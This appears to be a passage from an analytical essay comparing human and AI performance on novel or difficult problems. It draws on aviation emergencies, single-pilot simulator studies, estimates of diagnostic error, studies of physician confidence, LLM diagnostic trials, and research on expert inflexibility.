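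In 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed violently six minutes after take-off and damaged many other systems. The crew spent 50 minutes working through computer messages while new ones kept appearing. They correctly rejected the computer's suggestion to transfer fuel between tanks, because one of the tanks was damaged. Chandra and colleagues say that the captain "reframed the situation", going back to the basic principles of flight to work out how to control the aircraft with the systems that still worked. He landed an hour and 50 minutes after the failure, and nobody was hurt.

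These three cases are some of the strongest evidence that people can handle novel situations. No procedure fully covered any of them, and on Qantas 32 following the instructions would have made things worse. People can also survive a failure without understanding it. The captain of Qantas 72 couldn't diagnose the fault, but he dealt with it by finding instruments he could trust.

But the pilots in these cases were not working alone. Qantas 32 happened to have five pilots on board, because one captain was assessing the captain in command and another was assessing the assessor. Automation also affected the landing on the Hudson. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* notes that when the captain pulled back to raise the nose just before touchdown, the aircraft's protection against stalling limited how far the nose would rise, which may have helped or hindered him.

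Chandra and colleagues observe that the crews who survived had more experience than the crews who died, and made better decisions. Experience probably did matter, but the cases also differed in difficulty:

| Flight | When the trouble began | Could the crew identify the fault? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | In the cruise | No | All survived |
| Qantas 32 | Six minutes after take-off | Yes, the engine failure | All survived |
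| US Airways 1549 | About two minutes after take-off | Yes | All survived |
| Lion Air 610 | During take-off | No | All died |
| Ethiopian 302 | Shortly after take-off | No | All died |

Only the two crews who died had both a fault they couldn't identify and very little height. Without more cases, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the pilots and how much from the problem. Chandra and colleagues note that the surviving crews were probably native speakers of English, the language of most manuals and warnings. They can't separate the effect of language from that of experience. The FAA chose all five accidents as relevant examples, so they aren't a random sample.

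Studies that choose cases by their outcome also can't show how often pilots succeed. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, deliberately studied accidents in which pilots had prevented something worse. They conclude that pilots know when to depart from a checklist and can solve new problems by trial and error, and they list calmness, persistence, good communication and a military background among the things that helped. This is good evidence that pilots can do these things, but the study left out crews who tried something new and crashed. Some of those crews may have been calm and persistent too, so the study can't establish how much these traits helped.

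Ordinary failures are less dramatic and probably more informative. Chandra and colleagues searched a US database of confidential safety reports and analysed 20 in which a malfunction threatened, or could have threatened, the crew's control of the aircraft. Crews had trouble working out what was wrong in about half of the cases, and couldn't fix the problem in the air in nearly all of them. Most crews turned back, landed somewhere else or carried on to their destination as a precaution. In one case, several instruments failed at once, and the crew diverted after searching the handbook for some time and finding nothing that fitted.

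A crew that diverts has recognized that it no longer understands the aircraft well enough to continue. People who say that human failures under novelty are milder than AI failures credit humans with this kind of recognition, and it seems fairly common here. But the evidence is one-sided, since a crew has to notice a problem and survive it before anyone can write a report.

A larger study of the same database, by Burian and Barshi, was less encouraging. According to Chandra and colleagues, it found 107 relevant reports of abnormal events and emergencies, and crews handled the situation well in only 25 of them. Pilots did well in the emergencies they had trained for, but training covered only a few of the emergencies that occurred. No collection of reports or famous accidents can directly show how many aircraft are rescued for each one lost.

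### One pilot or two

NASA and the FAA studied what a second pilot contributes by removing one pilot from some crews in a simulator experiment. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues) covers one of the experiment's six failures, a hydraulic leak. Eighteen crews from five airlines flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, and one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems began leaking about five minutes before the descent. Six crews had both pilots in the cockpit. In another six, the captain was resting and returned two minutes after the first warning. In the remaining six, one pilot did everything.

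All 18 landed safely at Albuquerque. Two-pilot crews began the correct checklist after 0.9 minutes on average. The single pilots and the crews with a resting captain both took about three times as long. For the crews with a resting captain, most of the delay was the two minutes the experimenters had imposed. The single pilots were slow because the failure had disconnected the autopilot, so they had to fly by hand while looking for the right page. Once they started the checklist, they didn't take significantly longer than the others to finish it.

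Most worryingly, two of the six single pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One meant to hold his altitude but selected the wrong mode, and dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. The other was so busy with the checklist that he flew without an autopilot for almost ten minutes, hardly touching the controls, while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet. It stayed on course because it was well trimmed, and air traffic control had already cleared the descent. Nothing like this happened in the 12 flights with a second pilot on board.

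That apparently large difference comes from only 18 flights, two of which went wrong this way. If crew size had no effect, both would still fall among the six single-pilot flights by chance about one time in ten.

A second pilot's return from a rest caused a different kind of error. One captain came back, saw the checklist open on the first officer's lap and assumed that he had completed the first part. The first officer hadn't, so the hydraulic pumps stayed on, which risked burning out a motor or starting a fire. The captain hadn't seen the problem develop, and the first officer hadn't told him where to begin.

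Pilots flying alone gave the safety of the flight a median rating of 5 on a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). With two pilots, they rated it acceptable. Kramer and colleagues conclude that flying with fewer than two pilots would require significantly redesigned automation that gives much more support. This agrees with the European study of smaller crews, though the evidence comes from a cockpit that Boeing designed for two people. They also write that workload rose to moderate levels for single pilots, but they found no significant difference in workload between the three arrangements.

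The experiment tested how pilots handle a heavy workload more than how they handle novelty. The hydraulic leak set off clear warning lights and had its own checklist, and the pilots knew that their two days of tests would include failures. Without a checklist, a second pilot might help more, as on Qantas 32, where several people questioned the computer's advice together, or might add little, as on Air France 447, where nobody in the cockpit recognized the stall. To find out which is more typical, researchers would have to give single pilots and full crews the same unfamiliar failure without telling them to expect one.

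## How physicians perform on difficult and unusual cases

A physician who gets a diagnosis wrong may never find out, because the patient recovers anyway or goes to someone else, whereas a pilot who mishandles an emergency usually finds out within minutes. Medicine is therefore a good field for studying whether people recognize when a problem is beyond their ability, as well as how badly they perform when it is.

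### How often physicians get the diagnosis wrong

In the best-known estimate for the United States, 795,000 people die or become permanently disabled each year after a missed or late diagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000 (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023, *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*).

Nobody counted these people. Newman-Toker and colleagues calculated the number from

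serious harms = cases of the disease × share missed or diagnosed late × share of those errors that cause serious harm.

About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year. Physicians initially miss 17.5% of these strokes, or about 166,000, and a little over half of the misses lead to serious harm, meaning death or permanent disability, in about 94,000 cases. The researchers made the same calculation for 14 other dangerous diseases, all vascular events, infections or cancers. They then applied average error rates to the remaining diseases in these three groups, which brought the total to 603,000 serious harms. In earlier clinical studies, the three groups accounted for 75.8% of serious harm from diagnostic error, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

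The weakest number in this calculation is probably the share of errors that cause serious harm. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), an editorial in the same journal, points out that this share is based on five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two asked physicians to recall an error, and people tend to recall the ones that ended badly. Two others searched medical records for signs of trouble, which also favours harmful cases. The fifth used voluntary incident reports and probably missed many harms. It is also often unclear whether the correct diagnosis would have saved the patient.

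The editorial also questions how Newman-Toker and colleagues counted cases. They included patients whose hospital record listed the disease as a secondary diagnosis, and American hospitals have a financial reason to record many secondary diagnoses. Counting only main diagnoses gives a total of 549,000, which is closer to the truth according to the editorial.

The error rates are uncertain too. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* examined 122,289 hospital admissions for stroke and found a potential diagnostic error in 9.7% of them. After subtracting the emergency visits that such patients would have made anyway, the rate was 5.7%, about a third of Newman-Toker's. If 5.7% is right and nothing else changes, the estimate of serious harms from missed strokes falls from 94,000 to about 31,000. The dispute predates the 2023 estimate. In 2022,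 Newman-Toker led a federal report on emergency departments. According to *Framing diagnostic error*, the report estimated that errors occurred in nearly 6% of visits and serious preventable harm in 0.3%. *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report* recounts that ten organizations of emergency physicians objected to the report's references and reading of the data.

Other researchers read patients' records and judge each case. A team led by Andrew Auerbach and Jeffrey Schnipper reviewed 2,428 patients at 29 American teaching hospitals who had died or moved to intensive care. They found a diagnostic error in 23% and judged that errors had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *New Research Identifies High Rates and Common Causes of Diagnostic Errors* (2024), the researchers warn that these patients all had bad outcomes, so the 23% rate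 does not apply to hospital patients in general. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 15% of 347 patients, and most of the patients with errors suffered at least minor harm as a result. HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) reports harmful errors in about 7% of general medical patients. Reviewers usually know how the case ended, which can make the right diagnosis look more obvious than it was at the time.

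For a comparison with AI, the rate of serious misdiagnosis matters more than the national total, and it depends heavily on whether we count all visits or only patients with a dangerous disease. Americans make over a billion medical visits a year, and Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 1,000 leads to serious harm from a misdiagnosis. But when a patient has one of the dangerous diseases, there is about an 11% chance that physicians miss it at first. The choice of rate can bias a comparison toward either side, since physicians look much better per visit than they do among sick patients. Medical experts generally consider a miss rate of 0.5–1% acceptable for dangerous diseases, so physicians as a group fall far short of their profession's standard.

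### Rare diseases

Newman-Toker and colleagues didn't set out to study novelty, but their figures allow a rough check of whether physicians do worse on diseases they seldom see. These are seven of the ten vascular events and infections they analysed:

| Disease | US cases per year | Share missed or diagnosed late |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% |
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% |
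| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% |
| Blood clot in a vein | 320,000 | 20.4% |
| Tear or bulge in the aorta | 96,000 | 35.6% |
| Meningitis or encephalitis | 47,000 | 25.6% |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% |

Physicians miss rare diseases more often than common ones, but the pattern is weaker for cancers. For instance, they miss lung cancer more often than melanoma, although lung cancer is about three times as common.

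Rarity may not be the cause, though. A heart attack often causes chest pain, and hospitals have quick tests for it. A spinal abscess can begin as back pain, which nearly always has a harmless explanation. A physician who knows a great deal about spinal abscesses may still reasonably decide not to scan everyone with back pain, and she will then miss some abscesses even though she lacks no knowledge or skill.

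Most of the harm also comes from diseases that every physician knows. This estimate attributes 94,000 serious harms a year to missed strokes and 5,000 to missed spinal abscesses. The national totals therefore show many diagnostic failures, but mostly on fairly familiar diseases.

### Confidence on easier and harder cases

In *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests*, Meyer, Payne and Meeks (2013) tested whether physicians notice when a case is too hard for them. They gave 118 general internists from across the United States four written cases each, two easier and two harder. The information came in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and the results of the tests that settle the diagnosis. After each stage, the physicians listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

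Physicians were right in 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell much less, from 7.2 to 6.4.

The internists were almost always wrong on the harder cases, yet on average they felt nearly as sure as they had on the easier ones. This is strong evidence against one argument for letting humans work alone, that people who fail under novelty can at least tell when they are likely to be wrong. In the harm formula used earlier, this overconfidence mostly affects *u*, the chance that nobody corrects an error in time, because a physician who feels sure has little reason to look for her own mistake.

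One possible explanation is that a case is often hard because it looks like something else. When the symptoms of an unusual disease closely match those of a common one, the physician will think of the common one, find that it fits, and feel no difficulty. The pilot of Air France 447 who thought he was flying too fast may have been in a similar position. A patient whose symptoms match nothing would be just as hard to diagnose, but the physician would probably notice the difficulty. The experiment included only two harder cases, so it can't show whether physicians also stay confident when nothing fits.

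The physicians' requests for help are more encouraging than their confidence ratings, which hardly changed with difficulty. Before the physicians saw the final test results, Meyer and colleagues asked whether they would want more tests, a second opinion, an informal chat with a colleague, a referral, or reference materials. They asked for reference materials more often on harder cases. But physicians who were more confident asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence can keep physicians from getting the information that would correct it.

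The 5.8% also doesn't measure how often physicians would solve such cases in practice. The physicians said which resources they would want, but the score doesn't include what they would have learned from a colleague or a specialist. In practice, an internist can also see the patient again. Practice is harder in other ways, because whoever writes a case has already chosen which facts to include, while a patient may not mention the important symptom. A rating of 6.4 out of 10 may mean only that a physician considered the diagnosis a sensible place to start, not that it had a 64% chance of being right. That would explain why the ratings were high, but not why they changed so little.

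### Whether physicians can tell which answers are wrong

Calibration is the agreement between how confident someone is and how often they are right. It requires both keeping overall confidence in line with accuracy and recognizing which answers are more likely to be wrong. A physician who is too confident overall can still be much more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. This second ability matters more for working alone, because she can use it to decide which patients to refer. Four cases per physician are too few to measure it well.

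For the preprint *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) asked 52 French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists to read 60 short descriptions of patients with acute headaches. The physicians decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours, then marked their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). Half of the patients needed it because they had at least one red flag, such as a fever, a stiff neck or a very sudden onset.

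They were right 78.6% of the time and their average confidence was 87.5%. Of the 52 physicians, 46 were overconfident. A gap of nine points is modest, and much less alarming than the results on Meyer's harder cases. Average confidence also depended on whether the answer was right:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 89.0% | 84.2% |
| Non-urgent cases | 87.7% | 81.7% |

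So the physicians had some sense of which answers were wrong, but the differences in confidence were small, only four points for the typical physician. A physician who would call a colleague at 84% confidence would probably also call at 89%. The physicians were also more confident when they wrongly sent an urgent patient home, the more dangerous error, than when they raised a false alarm.

Confidence again did not track difficulty. In the typical case with exactly one red flag, 57.7% of answers were correct, compared with about 87% in cases with none or several, yet average confidence was about the same across these groups. This agrees with Meyer's result and is based on many more cases and a better scale.

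At the end, the physicians estimated how many of the 60 cases they had got right. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that the physicians underestimated their score by about ten points, but the median estimate they give (83.3%) is higher than the median score (78.3%), so this result is hard to trust.

The differences between the specialties show how much can hide behind similar accuracy:

| Average per physician | Neurologists | General practitioners |
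|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of 60 | 48.9 | 46.6 |
| Urgent cases missed, out of 30 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| False alarms, out of 30 | 6.8 | 2.8 |

The general practitioners missed about two and a half times as many urgent patients. They weren't significantly worse at telling urgent patients from non-urgent ones, but they wanted stronger evidence before calling a headache urgent. This may be sensible in a practice where most headaches are harmless. An AI that matched the general practitioners' accuracy could miss as many urgent patients as they did, or it could miss fewer and order more unnecessary scans. If missing a brain haemorrhage is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, an AI that missed more urgent patients would do much more harm.

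None of this was very novel for the participants, who reported seeing an average of 24 patients a month with such headaches. They seem unlikely to judge their own answers more accurately in an unfamiliar field, but this experiment can't confirm that.

### Feedback and calibration

If physicians are badly calibrated because they seldom learn how their cases turned out, feedback should improve their calibration. An earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues suggested that it does. Participants diagnosed three cases and rated their confidence, and some then saw the correct diagnoses. Physicians who received this feedback were better calibrated on three new cases.

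But those cases were easy, and nearly everyone got them right. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) gave harder cases to 69 first-year general practice residents in Rotterdam. Each resident diagnosed 12 written cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis after every case.

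The residents scored 42% on average and were somewhat overconfident. Feedback did not significantly improve their calibration. It seems to have lowered their confidence mostly in the wrong place:

| Average confidence (1 to 9) | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cases they got right | 6.49 | 5.90 |
| Cases they got wrong | 5.30 | 5.11 |

Without feedback, residents were 1.19 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With feedback, the difference was 0.79 points. The residents had apparently learned that they were making mistakes, and became more cautious about all their diagnoses, including the correct ones.

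This also suggests a less favorable explanation for the earlier success, which Kuhn and colleagues raise. Someone who learns that she is nearly always right can become well calibrated by always reporting high confidence, without considering each case. She would then be badly calibrated as soon as the cases got harder. The same could happen to a physician or an AI faced with something new after years of being well calibrated on routine work.

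This ability may still be trainable. The residents had only 12 cases to learn from, nothing was at stake, and the feedback named the correct disease without explaining which clue they had missed. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that feedback on the residents' reasoning might work better.

### AI on difficult cases

In one randomized trial, fifty American physicians in general specialties had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use their normal reference works and search the web, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps, as well as the final answer.

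Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers estimated that it scored 15.5 points higher than physicians using ordinary references, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 29.5.

GPT-4, now several generations old, outscored physicians who could consult reference books. The cases were unpublished and based on real patients, so the model had probably not seen the answers in training. But the researchers had refined its instructions over several attempts and included an example of a good answer. The model also worked from a summary that a clinician had prepared and did not have to interview a patient. The sample was only six cases, so the interval is wide.

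In this trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 got little benefit from it and did worse than the model by itself. This is a problem for the view that a supervising physician makes AI safer, and it makes Ezekiel Emanuel's worry about keeping a human in the loop look plausible. But the physicians were using GPT-4 as an adviser and had no special training in how to use it. Someone whose job is to check an AI's finished diagnosis for dangerous mistakes might do better.

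*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a more realistic test from Microsoft, based on 304 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which physicians discuss a puzzling patient. The physician or AI system being tested has to ask questions, order medical tests and decide when there is enough information to make a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates existing language models through these steps. It was reportedly four times as accurate as experienced physicians. It was also more accurate than the same kind of model used off the shelf, at less than half the estimated cost of care.

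If the system was four times as accurate, the physicians were right at most a quarter of the time. They had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. In practice, a general physician with a baffling case would look things up and refer the patient, and a large hospital would have several specialists discuss it. The result shows that the system is more accurate than one unaided physician. In Mollick's terms, such a physician may be the "best available human" in a remote clinic with no internet connection, but not in a teaching hospital.

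Tests like this one also leave out ordinary patients. Every patient in the series has a diagnosis worth publishing, so suspecting rare diseases helps on the test. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one in 10,000 people with back pain has a certain rare infection, and that an AI detects 95% of the infections but wrongly suspects one in 2% of everyone else. It would do very well on a set of published cases, but in a clinic it would raise about 200 false alarms for every infection it found. To know whether it should work alone, we would also need its results on patients with ordinary back pain.

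### Exam questions with the familiar answer removed

Models do very well on medical exam questions, perhaps partly because they recognize them. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by taking 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard set and replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. The patient and the medical facts stayed the same, so a model that had worked out the original answer should still choose correctly.

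All six models did worse. These are the three for which the results are clearest:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 5 and 11 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 3 and 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 13 and 39 |

The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model lost how much. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the fewest points, but o3-mini's errors went up almost fivefold, a larger proportional increase than Llama's.

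Bedi and colleagues conclude that such systems should not work autonomously until they can handle novel scenarios. The first part of their evidence is good, since a small change that keeps the medical content the same should not triple anyone's errors. But they tested no physicians, and the altered questions may be harder for people too. A candidate who half remembers the right answer can recognize it among the original options, but the altered question requires her to be confident enough to reject every disease or treatment listed. Many physicians would probably hesitate and choose the least bad option. Without physicians' scores, we don't know whether the models are more brittle than people or whether the altered questions are harder for both.

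The six models are also from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how models perform in late 2026. The method is still useful because anyone can apply it to new models and to physicians.

Choosing "None of the other answers" requires a model to notice that something is missing, which is close to the ability a physician needs when deciding to refer a patient, but it doesn't measure confidence. A fair comparison would have models and physicians rate their confidence on the same cases, easy and hard, and then check whose ratings were lower when they were wrong. Lakhlifi and colleagues write that accurate confidence still seems to be limited to humans, but their experiment included no AI, and the four-point difference in their physicians' confidence between right and wrong answers is not hard to beat.

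### Difficult cases and novel cases

The results on hard cases are good evidence for part of the "humans fail too" reply. Physicians working within their own field can be wrong more than nine times out of ten. But these studies select cases that are difficult, not necessarily novel, and selecting for difficulty makes the result partly true by definition, as on Xu and colleagues' scale for distorted pictures.

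This kind of selection also makes the AI look better relative to physicians. Suppose a physician and a model are each right on 80% of patients and their errors are independent. If we keep only the patients the physician got wrong, she scores zero and the model still scores 80%. Published puzzles have a milder form of this bias, since a journal is more likely to print a case that stumped someone. Cases chosen because models fail them would make physicians look better in the same way.

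Kuhn's experiment shows that difficulty and novelty can differ greatly. Its 12 diseases included rosacea, scarlet fever and heart failure, and one patient had stopped menstruating because she was pregnant. Experienced general practitioners often see such patients, but first-year residents may not have seen them before. The residents rated how many patients with each disease they had seen, from 1 (none) to 5 (many), and the average rating was 2.4. These ratings would be a nearly ideal measure of novelty because they don't depend on how well the residents performed, but Kuhn and colleagues used them only to check that the two groups were similar. Comparing each resident's accuracy and confidence on diseases they had never seen with their accuracy and confidence on diseases they had seen often would directly test how novelty affects physicians.

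A case that is novel to a physician may be well covered in a model's training data. A general practitioner could work for decades without seeing a spinal abscess, while a language model has probably been trained on hundreds of descriptions of one. If the model diagnoses it and she doesn't, that is very useful to the patient, but it shows that the model has more medical knowledge, not that it generalizes better to things outside its training data. The exam questions may present the reverse case, where something is novel to a model but not to a physician. The models had trouble with a rearranged list of answers, which doesn't make the patient any more unusual to a physician.

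A new disease would be novel for both physicians and AI models, as COVID-19 was in early 2020. Auerbach, Astik and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, studied errors in hospital patients suspected of having COVID-19. To separate the effect of novelty from the strain on hospitals, researchers would have to compare these patients with others who had a familiar lung infection in the same wards during the same weeks. They could then test a model on the same cases, provided that it had not been trained on anything about the pandemic.

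## How experts perform outside their specialty

A case outside one expert's specialty is usually routine for another expert. Such cases are easier to study than a new disease because researchers can give the same kind of problem to experts inside and outside the specialty and compare the results. The comparison also helps separate novelty from difficulty, since a patient who baffles a cardiologist may be an easy case for a rheumatologist.

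### How specialists read cases from other fields

Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, tested whether specialists tend to see diseases from their own field in patients who have something else. They gave four cases each to 32 board-certified physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine and analysed what the physicians said as they worked.

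The specialists considered more diagnoses inside their field than outside it, and gave the inside ones higher probabilities. Hashem and colleagues describe this as trying to "pull" cases toward the specialty. The experiment was small, and they claim only that the data "seem to confirm" their hypothesis. Later tests may also rule out the extra diagnoses, so considering them doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong final diagnosis.

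A specialist can do this without being vain or ignorant. She learns how common each disease is from her own patients, and other physicians have already selected those patients for her. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 60% of the people with a certain chest pain in a heart clinic have heart disease, but only 20% of those on a general ward do. Some of them also have a symptom that is twice as common when the pain comes from the heart. For a patient with this symptom, the probability of heart disease is

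(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 75% in the clinic, and

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 33% on the ward.

A cardiologist who assumes that a disease is as common on the ward as in her clinic will be 75% sure of a diagnosis that is wrong two times out of three, even though she has interpreted the symptom correctly. A machine-learning model can fail in the same way when a disease is more common in its training data than in the hospital that uses the model.

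### Hospital patients treated outside the subspecialty

Researchers have compared hospital records to find out whether patients suffer when physicians work outside their specialty. *Do subspecialists working outside of their specialty provide less efficient and lower-quality care* (Weingarten, Lloyd and colleagues, 2002) examined 5,112 admissions for pneumonia, heart attack, heart failure or bleeding in the upper gut, under 301 physicians at six hospitals around Cleveland. A gastroenterologist treating pneumonia, for example, was working outside her subspecialty.

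For three of the four conditions, patients stayed longer under a subspecialist from the wrong field, even after adjustment for how ill they were:

| Condition | Compared with subspecialists in the right field | Compared with general internists |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23% longer | 16% longer |
| Bleeding in the upper gut | 22% longer | 15% longer |
| Pneumonia | 14% longer | 18% longer |

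Patients treated by subspecialists outside their field were also more likely to die in hospital. Weingarten, Lloyd and Braunstein's *Subspecialists- Do They Provide Better Quality and More Efficient Care* (2000), an earlier summary of the same data, reports that these patients' odds of dying were 1.46 times as high as those of patients treated by a subspecialist in the right field, with all four conditions combined. If 5% of patients died under a subspecialist in the right field, about 7% would die under one outside it. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

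The comparison with general internists is more surprising because they aren't specialists in heart failure either, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't easily explain the extra days. Subspecialists may get out of practice at general medicine, or they may have had different patients.

These patients were not randomly assigned to physicians. A patient with pneumonia may be under a cardiologist because he already has heart disease, and he might then stay in hospital longer whoever treats him. The severity adjustment removes only the differences that the severity score measures. Doyle (2020), in *Physician Characteristics and Patient Survival*, warns that such sorting can distort comparisons between types of physician. He addresses this by using variation in which physicians happen to be available when a patient arrives through the emergency department.

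At a small hospital in rural Norway, whether a patient with heart trouble gets a cardiologist depends largely on the week of admission. Two senior physicians are on duty for internal medicine on weekdays and one at weekends, and they work there for a week or two at a time. *Relevant vs non-relevant subspecialist for patients hospitalised in internal medicine* (Berg, Hurtig and Steinsbekk, 2022) analysed 11,059 admissions there. In 73% of them, a subspecialist in the right field was on duty during the first three days. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and the type of disease, there was no significant difference in readmissions, deaths or length of stay between these patients and the rest.

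The Norwegian and Cleveland studies nearly agree on deaths, although they appear to contradict each other. In the Norwegian study, patients with the right subspecialist had 0.71 times the odds of dying. Equivalently, patients without one had 1.41 times the odds, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 2.08, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a doubling of the odds. The two studies point in opposite directions only on length of stay, since the Norwegian patients stayed slightly longer with the right subspecialist, perhaps by chance.

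The Norwegian study may also have missed a real difference. Berg and colleagues knew who was on duty but not who treated each patient, so they assumed it was the better qualified of the two on duty. When a colleague checked 25 records that supposedly involved the right subspecialist, four didn't mention one. The recorded diagnosis also came from the physician who discharged the patient. If specialists tend to diagnose conditions from their own field, the study will have counted some misdiagnosed patients as treated by the right specialist.

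Berg and colleagues suggest another explanation. Physicians who cover the emergency room, the wards and the clinic in a small hospital may become specialized in working broadly. If so, the same cardiologist might treat pneumonia poorly in Cleveland but well in rural Norway.

The Cleveland study also gives some support to the "humans fail too" reply. Subspecialists working outside their field cared for 25% of the patients in the study, so hospitals often do let experts work outside their specialties, though not to the extent of letting cardiologists perform brain surgery.

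Some experts think hospitals shouldn't let subspecialists work outside their own field. In Hospital Peer Review's *Restrict subspecialists to their own field or risk quality problems* (2002), the health care consultant Martin Merry blamed the practice partly on specialists who weren't busy enough in their own field. He wanted rules like those in surgery, where the scheduler would refuse to let a general surgeon book a brain operation. Anyone who cites current practice to support delegating work to AI is likely to hear that current practice is too lax.

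### Experts after a change of rules

A gastroenterologist treating pneumonia can still rely on most of what she learned in medical school. Experiments with games can make more of an expert's knowledge inapplicable by changing the rules.

In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play a modified version of the game against a computer. Some changes were perceptual, and others altered the game's deeper structure. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that perceptual changes impaired novices more than experts, while structural changes impaired experts more. The usual explanation is that experts find it hard to replace procedures they have practised until they are automatic.

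Experts were still the better choice when the rules changed, because they beat the novices at the modified game even though their performance dropped more. For example, if an expert's score falls from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 50 to 45, the expert has lost four times as many points but still scores 25 points higher.

When we choose someone for an unfamiliar job, how well they will do it matters more than how far their performance will drop from its usual level. The drop matters when we have seen only their routine work, because we would then overestimate them by that amount. If an expert's score drops 20 points and a novice's drops 5, we would overestimate the expert by 20 points and the novice by 5. Similarly, an AI system described as brittle may perform much worse on unfamiliar work than on routine work, but still do better than the person who would otherwise do it.

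Experts sometimes perform worse than novices. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes an experiment by Marchant and colleagues in which accountants read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply the new information correctly, presumably because the novices had no habit of allowing those deductions. In Wiley's own experiment, people had to find a word that goes with three other words. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse when the words suggested a wrong answer related to baseball.

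Not every result of this kind has held up. In one experiment, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass, supposedly because they think of liquids in terms of not spilling them. A more controlled replication found that people with more experience of liquids did better.

Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies test experts on something they aren't experts in. Modified bridge is a new game, and nobody is an expert at it yet. This is a good reason not to call experts inflexible in their own field. It is less helpful for deciding whom to trust, because a client still considers his accountant an expert when the accountant has only just read about a new tax law.

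Bilalić and colleagues tested experts within their specialty by giving chess players positions with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution often kept even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least susceptible, so in chess, greater expertise seems to protect against this kind of rigidity.

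An earlier chess experiment by Saariluoma shows how strong the effect can be. When a familiar solution was available, only 11% of the solutions players chose were the best one. When moving one piece had ruled out the familiar solution, 69% of players found the best one. Each group had only six players. Players have trouble noticing that they are making this kind of mistake, because the familiar method still works and they have no reason to look further.

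### Routine and adaptive expertise

Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki proposed in 1986 that there are two kinds of expert. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately with procedures they have used many times. Adaptive experts can also invent a new procedure when the old ones don't fit. According to Global Cognition, a website on applied psychology, Hatano and Inagaki found both kinds among people who were already recognized as experts. Two people with equally good records on routine work could therefore perform very differently on unfamiliar problems, even if they scored the same on an exam of routine ones.

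*Under the hood of Adaptive Expertise*, a post on an education blog, explains that adaptive experts understand why and when their procedures work. If the rules of bridge change, a player who knows why a certain play usually wins, and not only that it does, can work out whether it still will. The post adds that rehearsal helps people adapt, because a fluent technique leaves them more attention for the unusual parts of a problem.

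The reason people develop one kind of expertise rather than the other is less certain. *Adaptive Expertise(適応的熟達)* (2026), personal notes in Japanese on Hatano and Inagaki's idea, attributes the difference to how persistently people asked why while learning, rather than to how much experience they have. On this account, people who practise for speed become routine experts, while those who reflect and try to understand become adaptive experts.

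The simulator experiment with engine and rudder failures is better evidence that the amount of practice isn't decisive, because pilots with varied practice did much better than others who had practised for just as long. However, the researchers changed how the pilots practised, not how much they reflected. The benefit also didn't clearly extend to an unrelated surprise, so adaptability may be a good understanding of a particular subject rather than a general talent for new situations.

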